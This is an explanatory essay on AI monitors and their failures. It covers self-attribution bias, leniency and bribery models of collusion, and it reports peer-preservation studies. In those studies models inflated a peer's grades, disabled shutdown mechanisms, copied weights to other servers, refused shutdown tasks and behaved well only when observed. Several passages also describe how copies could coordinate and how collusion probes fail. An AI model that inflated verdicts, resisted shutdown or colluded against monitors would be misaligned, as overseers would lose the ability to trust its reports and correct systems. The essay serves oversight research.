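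However, their formal definition covers only reports about the organisation that made or deployed the system. They call reports about other agents perhaps the hardest case to argue for, because it is unclear how much one agent can learn about another. This obstacle is smaller where agents share their work. The agents on OpenAI's message board could read one another's plans, and DeepMind's could examine one another's proofs. The ladder could be adapted to reports about other agents by putting the overseer on the first rung.

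A system would still need a rule for deciding when a reporting channel has failed. The mathematics agents sent their complaints to what looked like the right place and received no reply. They could not tell whether an organiser was still considering the complaints or would never read them. If a system treats silence from the overseer as failure, it may take a confidential matter to outsiders because someone was slow to answer. But if it keeps waiting for a reply, its warnings may never reach anyone. An overseer can avoid much of this problem by acknowledging each report promptly and stating when a person will look at it.

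## Leniency towards a peer, a copy or oneself

A monitor that reports misbehaviour can still mislead its overseer by understating how serious it is. *Leniency* is a monitor's tendency to judge some systems more mildly than the evidence warrants, without any agreement between the monitor and those systems. Researchers have looked for it when a model judges a system it has worked with, a copy of itself or its own earlier work.

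### Explaining a mild verdict

Suppose a monitor passes a run in which an agent leaked a password. If the monitor could not have detected the leak, whichever agent caused it, the failure is incompetence. If it judged the leak mildly because of whose run it was, the failure is leniency. If it coordinated with the agent to get the leak past the overseer, the failure is collusion.

An overseer can distinguish incompetence, leniency and collusion by changing one thing at a time. Suppose it shows the monitor records of 100 bad runs, attributes them to an unfamiliar system, and the monitor flags 90. In a fresh session, it attributes the same records to a long-standing partner, and the monitor flags 70. The ten misses in the first test point to incompetence. The drop of 20 is leniency, because only the stated source of the records changed. If the agent can then exchange messages with the monitor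 and the number of flags falls to 50, collusion becomes a possible explanation, though the agent might simply have persuaded an honest monitor. Collusion would be better supported if the agent misbehaved more when it knew that this particular monitor was watching.

Without such a comparison, incompetence can look like favouritism. Several studies had found that language models acting as judges prefer their own wrong answers to other models' right ones. But a model gives wrong answers mostly to questions it finds hard, and it may also be bad at judging anyone's answers to those questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four of these studies with a control: they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's preference changed.

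In a reading test, one small Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average 30% chance of being the better one, but it gave other models' wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more, so the 30% doesn't show favouritism towards itself. Google's Gemma-2-9B did favour its own wrong answers, by about 23 points, in a test of general helpfulness. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. Roughly half of the results were still statistically significant, so some real favouritism remained.

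It also matters whether a lenient monitor knows its verdict is too mild. A monitor that recognises a failure and reports a pass is dishonest. If its judgement itself has shifted, it is honest but unreliable, and penalties for lying do not address the problem. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, distinguish ordinary mistakes from knowing ones by examining what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They treat the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drove the model. In their simulations, some models mislabelled transcripts to influence the consequences, so a monitor can also give a false verdict for reasons that have little to do with the system it is judging.

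### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the main study of knowing leniency. Computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would misreport another model's performance if an honest report would get the other model shut down. They tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

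The model under test, called the critic, works at a fictional AI company. In one scenario it scores 20 of a peer's answers against a benchmark, and the company will retire the peer if the score falls below a threshold. The researchers chose the answers so that an accurate score would fall below it. In another scenario, the critic reviews a year of financial data for the peer and gives it a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, which call for a C under the company's guidelines, and a C triggers the peer's shutdown.

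Nobody asks the critic to protect the peer. A company file or a stored memory describes their past work together and includes a trust score out of 10, which is 9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. The answers and the guidelines determine the grade, so a good record doesn't justify giving the peer the benefit of the doubt here, though it can between colleagues in real life. The researchers measured inflated scores against a baseline, which should stop ordinary marking errors from counting as protection.

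All eight models protected their peers in some way, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more strongly. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes what some of them wrote on a scratchpad they had been told nobody would monitor. Gemini 3 Flash weighed reporting accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro made up elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the peer above the threshold. A critic that could not tell right answers from wrong would not have needed to invent these reasons. In some cases a critic graded accurately when it thought people were watching and inflated the scores when it thought they weren't.

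The study's most striking rates are for behaviours other than inflating grades. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a good peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server in up to 97%. An overseer might notice a changed setting or a copied file in a log, but a score that is slightly too high will go unnoticed unless somebody marks the answers again.

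Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. A refusal obstructs the overseer but doesn't mislead it as an inflated grade does, because the overseer knows that it has no grade.

Critics of earlier experiments on models that resist their own shutdown said the prompts pushed the models to resist. Google DeepMind found that this behaviour almost vanished once the prompts stopped stressing how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The scenarios are still artificial, because few real graders read in a company file that a low mark will cause a trusted partner to be deleted.

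Not all models behave this way. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Some overrode the instruction, some refused on moral grounds and some complied fully.

### Loyalty to AI systems or reluctance to do harm

A replication later in 2026 repeated the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios, protection again increased with the quality of the relationship. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, their results also differed from those they had published. Google may have altered the model without changing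 its name. The direction of the effect is much better established than any particular rate, so an overseer needs to measure how lenient its monitor is on the version it currently uses.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the rest of the history the same. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the AI peer and the human. The critics almost always made clear in their reports that they were assessing a person, so they had noticed the change.

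This result counts heavily against the idea that AI systems are loyal to their own kind, which predicts more protection for the AI peer. The original researchers left the cause open, suggesting role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, or a genuine motive to preserve other models. An overly broad idea of harm fits the new result well, because dismissal and shutdown can both look like harm to somebody. Role-playing also fits well, since the training data must contain many stories in which people cover for a colleague. A motive to preserve other models could also be present, but it isn't needed to explain the inflated grades.

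The overseer's choice of remedy depends on why the critic is lenient. If critics protected only AI systems, or only models from their own developer, the overseer could look for a monitor outside that group. But a critic that is reluctant to cause harm will be lenient towards anyone who stands to lose from its verdict, so keeping it from learning what happens after a low score would help more.

Using a larger model, or giving it more time to think, is a less dependable remedy. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which ranged from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected peers less, though not at every step up in size. The smallest model often failed to look up the relationship until the researchers added a reminder, which raised the share of runs in which it did so from about 46% to 99%. In tests of whether critics would copy a peer's weights, more reasoning made copying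 more frequent for Gemini 3 Flash and less frequent for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, and had no consistent effect on Kimi K3. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it nearly always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its reasoning and then gave a justification, so it had not misunderstood the task.

Further training may change the form that protection takes without reducing it. The replication tested three successive stages of OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour stayed at around 16%, but copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This change is worrying because the second behaviour is harder for an overseer to catch. However, a result from one small model may not carry over to larger ones.

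### When a model reviews what it has just done

Some developers have an agent check its own work, for instance by asking a coding agent whether the change it just wrote is safe to accept. The monitor and the monitored system are then the same model in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the judgement of ten models.

They kept the action the same and changed how they presented it. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a new conversation, supplied by a user. In the other versions, the action was part of the model's own side of the conversation, and the model rated it either in the same response or when the user asked for a rating in the next message.

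In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software faults, and the projects' own tests established which ones worked. When GPT-5 judged the fixes in new conversations, it rated a random working fix above a random failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it judged each fix in the message after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. Its ratings rose more for failing fixes than for working ones, so it was most lenient towards the fixes that an overseer most needs it to judge strictly.

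The effect could be much larger when safety was at stake. In one setting, models had written insecure code after following malicious instructions hidden in the files. They were five times as likely to approve this code when it was presented as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the effect.

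Models' favouritism towards their own work is a poor explanation for this. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code, or that another model had, typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Without the framing, models were not markedly more lenient towards their own work than towards other models' work. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar result. Telling that model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, although the older Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts attributed to Claude.

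The large effect in the coding tests needed both the conversation format and work that the model really had produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same format, as if it had written them, it still ranked 99% of the pairs correctly. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to act as coherent agents distorts their evaluations, much as people defend a decision once they have committed to it.

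This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. Developers often test a monitor on a stored set of actions that people or other models produced. On such a set, a model used to monitor itself would have looked almost perfect, and its performance would have dropped only when it began to judge its own live work. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so nobody yet knows how strong the effect is after hours of work. They do show that a monitor can approve its own misconduct without any scheme to deceive, so catching a monitor doing this does not prove collusion.

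### Why copies are not kin

Two copies of a model look like the closest possible relatives. Hamilton's rule weighs the benefit to a relative by relatedness, which is 1 for identical twins. If shared weights worked like shared genes, each copy would value the other's success as much as its own and would be a very bad monitor of the other.

Unlike natural selection, training doesn't normally reward a model for helping its copies, so shared weights need not give two copies a common interest. Each copy gets much of its immediate purpose from its instructions. In two of the four markets in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, but the agents traded on behalf of different people. Their assigned goals were opposed, since a better price for one was a worse price for another, but this doesn't establish that they bargained as hard as strangers would.

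Whether copies share a goal depends on what the goal refers to. Suppose training has given a model the goal of getting a high score for its own task. A copy working as an agent then scores well if its run passes, while a copy working as a monitor scores well by catching bad runs, so their goals conflict. But if training has given the model the goal of keeping its own version in service, both copies have the same goal, and the monitor has a reason to hide misconduct that might lead the developer to withdraw that version. An overseer that doesn't know which kind of goal its model has can't tell from the shared weights whether the copies are allies or rivals.

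Some experiments have tested whether models treat supposed copies as kin. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a game in which each received 10 points per round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. Each contributed point therefore gave both players 0.8 points, leaving the contributor with a net loss of 0.2. By Hamilton's rule, a player should contribute everything if its relatedness to the other player is above 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. A player that treated its opponent as a copy, with a relatedness of 1, would contribute all 10 points.

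The opponent's name affected how much the models gave, but not in the consistent way that kinship would predict. GPT-4o's opponent was really Claude Sonnet 4, but in some games the experimenters told GPT-4o that it was playing against GPT-4o. When both players had instructions to put the common good first, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points fewer per round than when it was told only that it faced another AI agent. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, it gave 3.0 points more. With reworded instructions and no reminder of the opponent's name, most of the differences shrank to less than a point. Claude Sonnet 4 did contribute more in some later games against three real copies of itself.

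Another possible explanation for the selfish players' generosity is that they expected their opponents to make the same choice as they did. If both players contribute the same amount, each gets back 1.6 points for every point it contributes, so contributing raises a player's score even if it cares nothing for the other player. Some models did remark that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

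A model can also favour the name it is told is its own, even when that name belongs to a different model. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair the names of AI models with pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in about 94% of its pairings when a single line of instructions identified it as ChatGPT, but in fewer than 1% when the line identified it as Gemini.

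The preference was much weaker in decisions with more to consider. GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software 5.74 out of 7 if the software used GPT and 5.62 if it used Gemini. When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. A bias this small could decide between two closely matched products but would seldom turn a clear failure into a pass. Stated authorship also had a small effect in the tests of code and transcripts.

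A copy can also be strict when instructed to be. In an experiment with an AI shopkeeper called Claudius, Anthropic added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, with revenue targets and a rule against low margins. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model, and their poor decisions more likely came from shared blind spots than from affection between copies.

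### Using a copy as monitor and hiding whose work it judges

A copy that judges an agent's work in a new conversation is therefore a much better monitor than the agent is when asked about its own work at the end of the task. A new conversation takes more computation than a follow-up question because the monitor must process the record again, but the extra computation is a small drawback if the alternative is five times as many approvals of insecure code. The overseer should also test the monitor on work that the same model has just produced, in the same format that will be used in practice.

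A model judging another model's work is not necessarily more impartial than one judging its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 models favoured their own, nine favoured other models' and three were close to neutral. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges tended to favour models from their own family, with this bias appearing in most of the pairs it tested. An overseer therefore has to measure the direction of each possible monitor's bias, which can't be inferred from the developer's name.

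Hiding the author's name is easy and should remove any bias that depends on it, but a model may still recognise its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them, especially in programming tasks. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that changing superficial features such as word choice reduced harmful self-preference without removing it. The judge could still recognise an answer by the opinion it expressed, which the overseer could not hide without removing the content the judge is supposed to assess.

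Leniency towards a peer depends less on the systems' names than on their relationship and the consequences of the grade. An overseer can leave any account of how well the two systems have worked together out of the record, and can decide on a shutdown separately from the grading. A capable monitor might still guess that a very low score will have serious results. To check whether this affects its grading, the overseer can give the monitor the same failed work in two separate sessions, saying in one that the grade is only for practice and in the other that a fail means shutdown. An accurate grader would give the same score both times.

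Hiding an agent's history also removes information that a fair monitor could use. An ambiguous file transfer is more suspicious if the agent has leaked passwords before. The overseer can let the monitor judge each run without the agent's record, then use that record to decide which doubtful cases to audit first.

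## Collusion between the monitor and the monitored system

Collusion occurs when the monitor and the monitored system coordinate to mislead the overseer for the benefit of one or both. It differs from leniency, which a monitor can show towards an agent that knows nothing about the monitor. Animal alarm calls are little help here, because a leopard can't reward a monkey for keeping quiet. But economists have studied inspectors and auditors who take bribes, and their models apply to any supervisor whose silence is valuable to somebody.

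Collusion requires four conditions. The monitored system must gain something from the monitor's silence, and some of that gain must reach the monitor or matter to it. The two must be able to reach an understanding, with or without exchanging messages. Each must also have a reason to keep to the agreement, since no court will enforce it. An overseer can prevent collusion by reliably removing any one of these conditions.

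### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

The economist Jean Tirole built the standard model of collusion in organizations in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal publication 1986). A *principal* (the overseer) hires an *agent* (the monitored system) to do a job and a *supervisor* (the monitor) to find out something about the agent that the principal cannot see.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job takes effort worth 160 from a slow worker and 60 from a fast one. Without a supervisor, the principal pays 160, because it needs the job done and cannot tell the two apart, and a fast worker keeps a surplus of 100. The supervisor looks for proof that the worker is fast, which would let the principal pay only 60. It does not always find proof, and it can hide proof but cannot forge it. Before the supervisor reports, the worker can offer it a bribe to claim that it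 found nothing, and in the model both sides keep any bargain they make. The principal then pays them both according to the report.

A fast worker would give up to 100 for the supervisor's silence, but the supervisor may not receive that much. Hiding a payment takes effort, and a bribe in the form of a gift may be worth less to the supervisor than to the worker. Leppämäki (1997), in *An Economic Theory of Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing in Organisations*, explains that economists usually value a bribe of *b* at *b*/(1 + *λ*) to the person who receives it, where *λ* represents these losses. If *G* is what the agent gains from silence and *t* = 1/(1 + *λ*) is the share that gets through, the largest bribe that can reach the supervisor is *tG*. The supervisor has no reason to accept it if the reward *R* for reporting is at least as large:

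*R* ≥ *tG*.

If the gain is 100 and a share of 0.3 of any bribe reaches the supervisor, the reward must be at least 30. The principal saves 100 on the worker's pay and spends 30 of it on the supervisor. Nobody pays a bribe, but preventing one costs the principal as much as the bribe would have been worth to the supervisor. If the whole bribe could reach the supervisor, the reward would have to be 100, which is everything the principal saved. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call rewarding the supervisor in this way a "bounty-hunter" scheme.

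The condition also means that harsh punishment of the agent can backfire. Kofman and Lawarrée's earlier *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) found that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer an auditor. Suppose an AI agent gains 40 by misbehaving, and a flag would remove that gain and lower its score by a further 60. The monitor's silence is then worth 100 to the agent. If the overseer raises the penalty to 160, silence is worth 200, and the reward needed to keep the monitor honest rises from 30 to 60. The paper also compares internal auditors, who are free but may collude, with external auditors, who are honest but expensive, and shows that the best contract may use external audits at random.

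Deterring bribery may not be worthwhile if few auditors would take a bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) that a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. This expense matters less with AI monitors, because giving a higher score in training costs the developer nothing. But a larger reward also gives the monitor more reason to raise false flags.

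### What the larger reward does to false flags

Tirole assumes that the supervisor cannot forge evidence, but an AI monitor can invent a flag, so his condition has to be combined with the earlier model of audits and penalties. In that model's main example, the reward for a flag was 1, and the overseer audited one flag in ten. Audits rejected 60% of the false flags they checked and 20% of the true ones, and a penalty above about 17 deterred false flags. If the reward rises to 30 to match a bribe, the penalty must rise to at least 30/(0.1 × 0.6) = 500 to deter them.

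Even this combination doesn't work. The overseer sometimes penalises true flags by mistake, so a monitor that reports honestly expects less than 30, while the bribe for silence is still worth 30. With *a* for the audit rate, *d* and *e* for the shares of false and true flags that audits reject, and *sM* for the expected penalty for a miss, the penalty *L* for a rejected flag must satisfy

*R*/(*ad*) < *L* < (*R* + *sM* − *tG*)/(*ae*).

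If the overseer never discovers misses, no penalty satisfies this unless the reward exceeds *tG*/(1 − *e*/*d*), which is 45 in the example. If audits rejected 50% of false flags and 40% of true ones, the reward would have to exceed 150 and the penalty 3,000.

| Largest bribe | Reward for a flag | Expected penalty for a miss | Penalties that keep the monitor honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | About 17 to 50 |
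| 30 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | None |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | About 17 to 50 |

As the last row shows, an expected penalty of 30 for a miss cancels the bribe, so the overseer can keep the reward small. If the overseer discovers one miss in ten, the penalty for each discovered miss would have to be 300. But a monitor facing such a penalty will flag almost anything, even though most agents offer no bribe. With a penalty of 25 for rejected flags, it would flag any run to which it assigned more than a 1.6% chance of being bad, compared with 50% without the penalty for misses.

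An overseer can penalise a monitor's misses only if it discovers them. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives monitors a reason to do their job even when watching takes effort and nobody else knows what they saw. The principal occasionally tells the worker, in secret, to shirk, and pays the monitor for reporting it. A monitor that neglects its work loses these payments. The contract also makes bribes less attractive, because the monitor cannot tell which cases the principal arranged. The contract fails if the worker tips off the monitor, but an overseer of AI systems can avoid this by inserting a stored record of a bad run, since there is then no live agent to warn the monitor.

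Arranged cases also help against collusion in which the monitor agrees beforehand to stop looking for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from collusion in which a supervisor agrees to misreport what it found. An AI monitor that had agreed to only skim an agent's records could truthfully report that it had seen nothing wrong, and an investigator who examined its reasoning would find no suppressed warning.

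### Two auditors who can expose each other

Kofman and Lawarrée's prisoner's dilemma model makes two corruptible auditors watch each other, so that nobody else has to watch them. Both examine the same agent, learn the truth and report at the same time. If their reports differ, the honest auditor can prove its case, so the principal gives it a reward *R* and imposes a penalty *P* on the other. An auditor that stays silent receives a bribe *B*.

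| | Auditor 2 reports | Auditor 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 reports | 0, 0 | *R*, *B* − *P* |
| Auditor 1 stays silent | *B* − *P*, *R* | *B*, *B* |

The first number in each cell is auditor 1's payoff. If *R* and *P* are both larger than *B*, each auditor does better by reporting, whether or not the other reports. Both would be better off if both stayed silent, but neither can rely on the other to do so.

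The agent now has to bribe two auditors out of the same gain. If the gain is 100 and 30% of it reaches the auditors, the agent can offer each a bribe worth at most 15, so a reward and a penalty of 16 are enough to deter collusion. The principal never pays the reward, because honest auditors agree.

Sending two auditors to every case is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also ask whether the principal could send the second only sometimes. In their solution, the principal doesn't tell the first auditor that it is first, and tells the second its position only some of the time. An auditor that knows it is second also knows that the first must have lied, and can earn a reward by exposing the lie. It therefore demands a bribe so large that the agent, which has already paid the first auditor, could not profit from paying both.

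Kofman and Lawarrée note that communication between the auditors would undermine the scheme and that repeated dealings make collusion more likely. An overseer of AI systems can prevent both more easily than an employer can, by running two monitors in separate sessions with no means of contact and deleting their memories afterwards. The second monitor requires only more computation. But two monitors that run the same model may make the same choice without any contact.

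### What could replace money between AI systems

An AI agent usually has no money to offer a monitor, but it may not need any.

A monitor that shares the agent's goal can benefit from staying silent without being paid. It stays silent when *tG* > *R*, where *G* is the agent's gain, *t* is how much that gain matters to the monitor, and *R* is the reward the monitor gives up. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, *rB* > *C*, with *R* as the cost of helping. Biologists can estimate *r* from how closely two organisms are related, but an overseer has no comparable way to measure *t*, even for two copies of one model.

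Leppämäki argues that people within organisations collude more often by exchanging favours than by paying bribes, as when a foreman and a worker cover up each other's mistakes. Such exchanges are efficient because nothing is lost in transfer. If two coding agents take turns reviewing each other's work, either can approve a bad change now in return for the same treatment later. If a monitor expects to need the other agent's silence later, and that silence would be worth 100 to it, it should value a 30% chance of getting it at about 30.

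In Leppämäki's model, this kind of collusion is impossible if the principal uses only the supervisor's reports on the agent, because the agent then has no favour to return. But the principal also loses whatever the agent knows about the supervisor. The principal should therefore use both parties' information about each other when it is equally valuable, despite the risk of collusion, and ignore the agent's when the supervisor's is much more valuable. An overseer could apply this by letting an agent review its own monitor only when the overseer has particular reason to distrust the monitor.

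Deleting the models' memories makes it hard for them to return favours between sessions, but it may not remove habits they learned earlier. If two models train together for thousands of rounds and each scores better when both are lenient, training could make them habitually lenient, even though neither remembers any particular favour.

Similar reasoning could take the place of both money and favours. Ordinary game theory assumes that each auditor takes the other's choice as given. But a monitor that knows the other monitor is a copy might reason that whatever it decides, the copy will probably decide too. If it puts the chance of this at *q*, it expects (1 − *q*)*R* from reporting and *B* − (1 − *q*)*P* from silence. Reporting is better only if

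(1 − *q*)(*R* + *P*) > *B*.

With a bribe of 15 and a reward and penalty of 16 each, the monitor reports only if *q* is below about 53%. If the reward and penalty add up to 300, it reports as long as *q* is below 95%. If it is certain that its copy will make the same choice, no reward or penalty is large enough to make it report. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one monitor's choice does not cause the other's, but an overseer also has to consider how a monitor actually reasons.

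### The dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people could prevent collusion among systems much more capable than themselves, even if they trusted none of the systems individually. He writes that collusion is easier among a few similar participants that communicate freely, make repeated decisions that the others can observe, and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. Developers can reverse these conditions by having many different systems propose answers and criticise one another's, restricting which systems can exchange messages, and using models that do not remember earlier decisions. Any one critic might then disrupt a deception. Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to do all this anyway, because varied critics also catch honest mistakes.

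Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks this underestimates such systems. If twenty of them would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he considers it hubris for a much less intelligent overseer to expect betrayal. Even without communicating, each could model the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how far they would cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough. People could not join in because they could not model the systems well enough. The systems' goals could differ, as long as they were not direct opposites.

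Drexler replied that rejecting a promising approach requires something like a theorem. He claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that doesn't would not refute him. He also objected to treating every capable system as a mind with far-reaching aims. Yudkowsky accepted that people might get fairly weak systems not to cooperate, but doubted that those systems could protect anyone from the stronger ones that would follow.

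Much of this disagreement is about the systems' goals. A monitor that assigns probability *p* to its partner keeping a bargain expects to gain from staying silent if *ptG* > *R*. With a reward *R* of 20 and a possible share *tG* of 30, *p* must exceed two-thirds. If the two could seize something that the monitor valued at 30,000, a probability of less than 0.1% would be enough, leaving aside any penalty for failure. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong for systems with goals about distant outcomes, because they don't need to predict one another very accurately when so much is at stake. If a monitor's only goal is to judge the record in front of it correctly, a share of any plot is worth nothing to it, and Drexler is right that it has no reason to join. Overseers cannot yet reliably tell which kind of monitor their training has produced.

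Drexler's conditions are also harder to meet than they look. One monitor watching one agent lacks the protection he expects from large numbers. The Hugging Face incident involved many agents, and none gave a warning. Their shared model and message board fit his list of conditions that favour collusion, but OpenAI had never approved the board. Restricting communication gives little protection if the agents can get around the restriction.

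One honest critic can disrupt a deception only if the overseer can tell which critic is honest. If five critics each wrongly flag 5% of good runs, and their errors are independent, 23% of good runs will draw at least one flag. The overseer could then easily mistake a warning about a real plot for another false alarm. The overseer also cannot cut off all communication between the agent and its monitor, because the monitor has to read the agent's work, and language models can hide information in ordinary-looking text.

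Yudkowsky's side has little evidence that existing models coordinate by predicting one another, and the inconsistent results of Long and Teplica's games don't add much. Two copies of the same model could coordinate by assuming that they think alike, but models with different training would have to predict each other in more detail.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that hostile systems could ally without any such prediction and without inspecting each other's code. Critics point out that colonial powers often fought one another instead of uniting against the people they colonised. That history is only mildly reassuring, because the powers' rivalry seldom left the colonised people better off.

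### Detectors that react to the invitation

In tests published before late 2026, some detectors separated colluding groups of AI agents from honest ones almost perfectly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that these tests had been too easy. The study simulated committees of three to eight agents, all running on the open model Qwen3-14B, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of these discussions, one or more members had secret instructions to steer the vote towards an option the evidence did not support, and they succeeded in 41% of those discussions.

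In earlier tests, every agent with such instructions had counted as a colluder and no honest agent had received any. A detector could therefore succeed by noticing the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions along with a note saying that they had decided to refuse. Their reconstruction of one published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons and 19% of agents with no special instructions. A better probe, which read the agents' activations, ranked colluders above refusers essentially every time. But after the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the text that the model was processing, it did so only 61% of the time, when chance would be 50%. (The probe had never seen such altered text in training, which may account for some of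 the drop.)

This is a serious defect in a tool for checking monitors, because a monitor that turns down an agent's offer is in the same position as the refusers. An overseer using the detector that flagged 85% of the refusers would suspect honest monitors almost as often as corrupt ones, and might penalise monitors for refusing, the conduct it most wants to encourage.

Other tests had made detectors look good by scoring them after the vote. Mohsin and Rahman showed that, at that point, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the wrong option could separate successful collusion from honest discussions almost perfectly. The rule detected no collusion before the vote, when a warning would be most useful.

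In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote. The best monitor of the agents' public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught just 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, mainly because the public record contained so little evidence. Researchers have compared probes with monitors that read only the conversation, and have instead taken the probes' higher scores as a sign that the other monitors read badly.

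To test whether a probe could detect the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents the same invitation and told them that the choice was theirs. About three quarters joined in, meaning that they either agreed in private or voted for the wrong option, but far fewer did both. A probe trained to distinguish agents that joined in from those that refused detected up to 45% of attempts, with false alarms in 1% of honest discussions. At those rates, about 31% of the probe's flags would be correct if one discussion in 100 involved attempted collusion, and about 4% if one in 1,000 did. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a different setting. It reached between 2.5% and 4% when the researchers moved the better-scoring probe between committee votes and reviews of computer code without adjusting its threshold. Detection was also less effective when the agents knew about the monitor.

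Nearly all the collusion in these tests began with an instruction or invitation from the researchers. The probe did no better than chance on records from another study, where agents had colluded without being told or invited to. A simple program that counted words did well on those records because the agents had discussed their collusion openly. An overseer should therefore keep reading agents' messages rather than rely only on a probe.

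### Pricing agents that know they are watched

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) studied coordination without an invitation or a private channel. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, each instructed to maximise its own firm's profit. Each unit cost $1 to supply. The firms would charge about $1.47 under full competition and about $1.93 if they acted together as a monopoly. The researchers measured collusion as the share of the extra monopoly profit that the firms captured, from 0 under competition to 1 under monopoly.

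| What the researchers added | Average price | Share of the extra profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Notice that behaviour would be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Notice that thoughts would be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Notice that both would be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Fines from an AI "warden" | $1.64 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |

None of these measures brought profits down to the competitive level. Telling the agents that their behaviour would be monitored lowered the average share by more than a third, but with only 20 repetitions of each version, the results are compatible with both no effect and quite a large one. The fines had a weak effect because they generally came to a few per cent of profits, while the firms were earning about 23% more than they would have under competition, so collusion was still profitable.

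However, the agents may have set some of the high prices because they were bad at the task, not because they were cooperating. When the researchers described the same task as an abstract mathematical problem, the agents charged an average of $2.83, far above the monopoly price, and earned less than they would have by competing. Instructions to avoid collusion also made this model's pricing less rational, whereas GPT-5.4 followed them better. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to stronger models.

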